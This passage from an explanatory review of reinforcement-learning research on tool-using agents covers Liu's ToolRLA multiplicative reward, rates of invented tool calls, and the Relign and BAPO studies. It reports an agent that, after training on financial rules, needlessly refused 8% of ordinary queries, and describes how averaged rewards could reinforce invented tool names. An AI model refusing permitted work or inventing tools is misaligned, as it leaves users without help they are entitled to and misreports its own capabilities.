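The search agents above have only one kind of tool. An agent with many tools can choose the wrong one, forget one or invent one, and a single verdict on the final answer doesn't distinguish these mistakes. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, scores them separately for an assistant to financial advisers, then multiplies the scores:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{inputs}}$$

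The first score is 0 if the agent used any invented tool name and 1 otherwise. The second is the share of the required tools that it called, and the third is the accuracy of the inputs it gave the tools. For example, the toolmaker's agent might need `sales_lookup` and `send_email`.

| What the agent does | Name | Coverage | Inputs | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both tools, with half of the inputs wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
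| Looks up the figure, then stops | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Looks up the figure, then calls an invented `notify_board` | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the three scores gives the invented tool zero, which can never be above the group's mean, so this part of the reward never encourages an invented name. Averaging them would give it 0.5, which could be above the mean if the other attempts in the group went badly, and GRPO would then reinforce it. The full reward also has terms for correct formatting and for avoiding unnecessary steps, and deducts ten points for breaking financial rules.

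In Liu's tests, the model trained with multiplied scores made tool errors on 15% of queries and completed 88%, compared with 22% and 80% for the model trained with added scores. Adding the scores worked no better than a simple reward for success or failure, so the detailed scores seem to have helped only in combination with the veto.

Invented tool calls fell from about 8% before reinforcement learning to under 1% after it. The prompt also listed every valid tool, and software checked each name before running a call and returned the list if the name was unknown. About 5% of the SFT examples showed an agent recovering from such an error. Liu reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much training contributed. A developer could add the list and the software check to any agent without training it.

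The reward may even discourage recovery. An agent that invents a tool, reads the error message and then picks the right one still gets zero for correctness, like an agent that never recovers. Although ToolRLA penalises invention, the same formula also gives zero to an agent that reports a required tool as unavailable without calling anything else, because its coverage is zero.

In a later stage of training, Liu used DPO to teach the agent which statements financial rules forbid, and the agent began needlessly refusing 8% of queries. Adding about 300 pairs that preferred a helpful answer to an overcautious one, and keeping the model closer to its earlier version, reduced needless refusals to 1.5%.

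These results need more independent checking than most because Liu is the sole author and the benchmark is private. The paper also analyses 200 failures, although a final completion rate of 91% on its 500 queries would leave only about 45.

### How much of the trade-off remains

Relign reduced hallucination and improved performance on its own test and on APIBench, which contradicts the idea that an agent must lose skill with tools to stop inventing them. But its models started from ordinary tool training and hallucinated at least half of their calls on a test full of impossible tasks. Yin and colleagues' claim concerned agents that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether Relign could reduce hallucination in such an agent without undoing what it had learned.

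BAPO comes closer, because it uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to reason and search, and rewards some admissions of ignorance. It kept nearly all the gain in accuracy and removed roughly 12 to 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. But its agents always had a working search tool, so the experiments can't show whether they would invent one if it were missing.

The results therefore show a smaller trade-off on the tasks tested, and suggest that much of what Yin and colleagues observed came from rewards and training tasks that made no allowance for stopping. Agents will probably still lose some right answers, because an agent that can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong will sometimes decline a question it would have got right. But Relign's results give no reason to think that agents must also get worse at choosing and calling tools.
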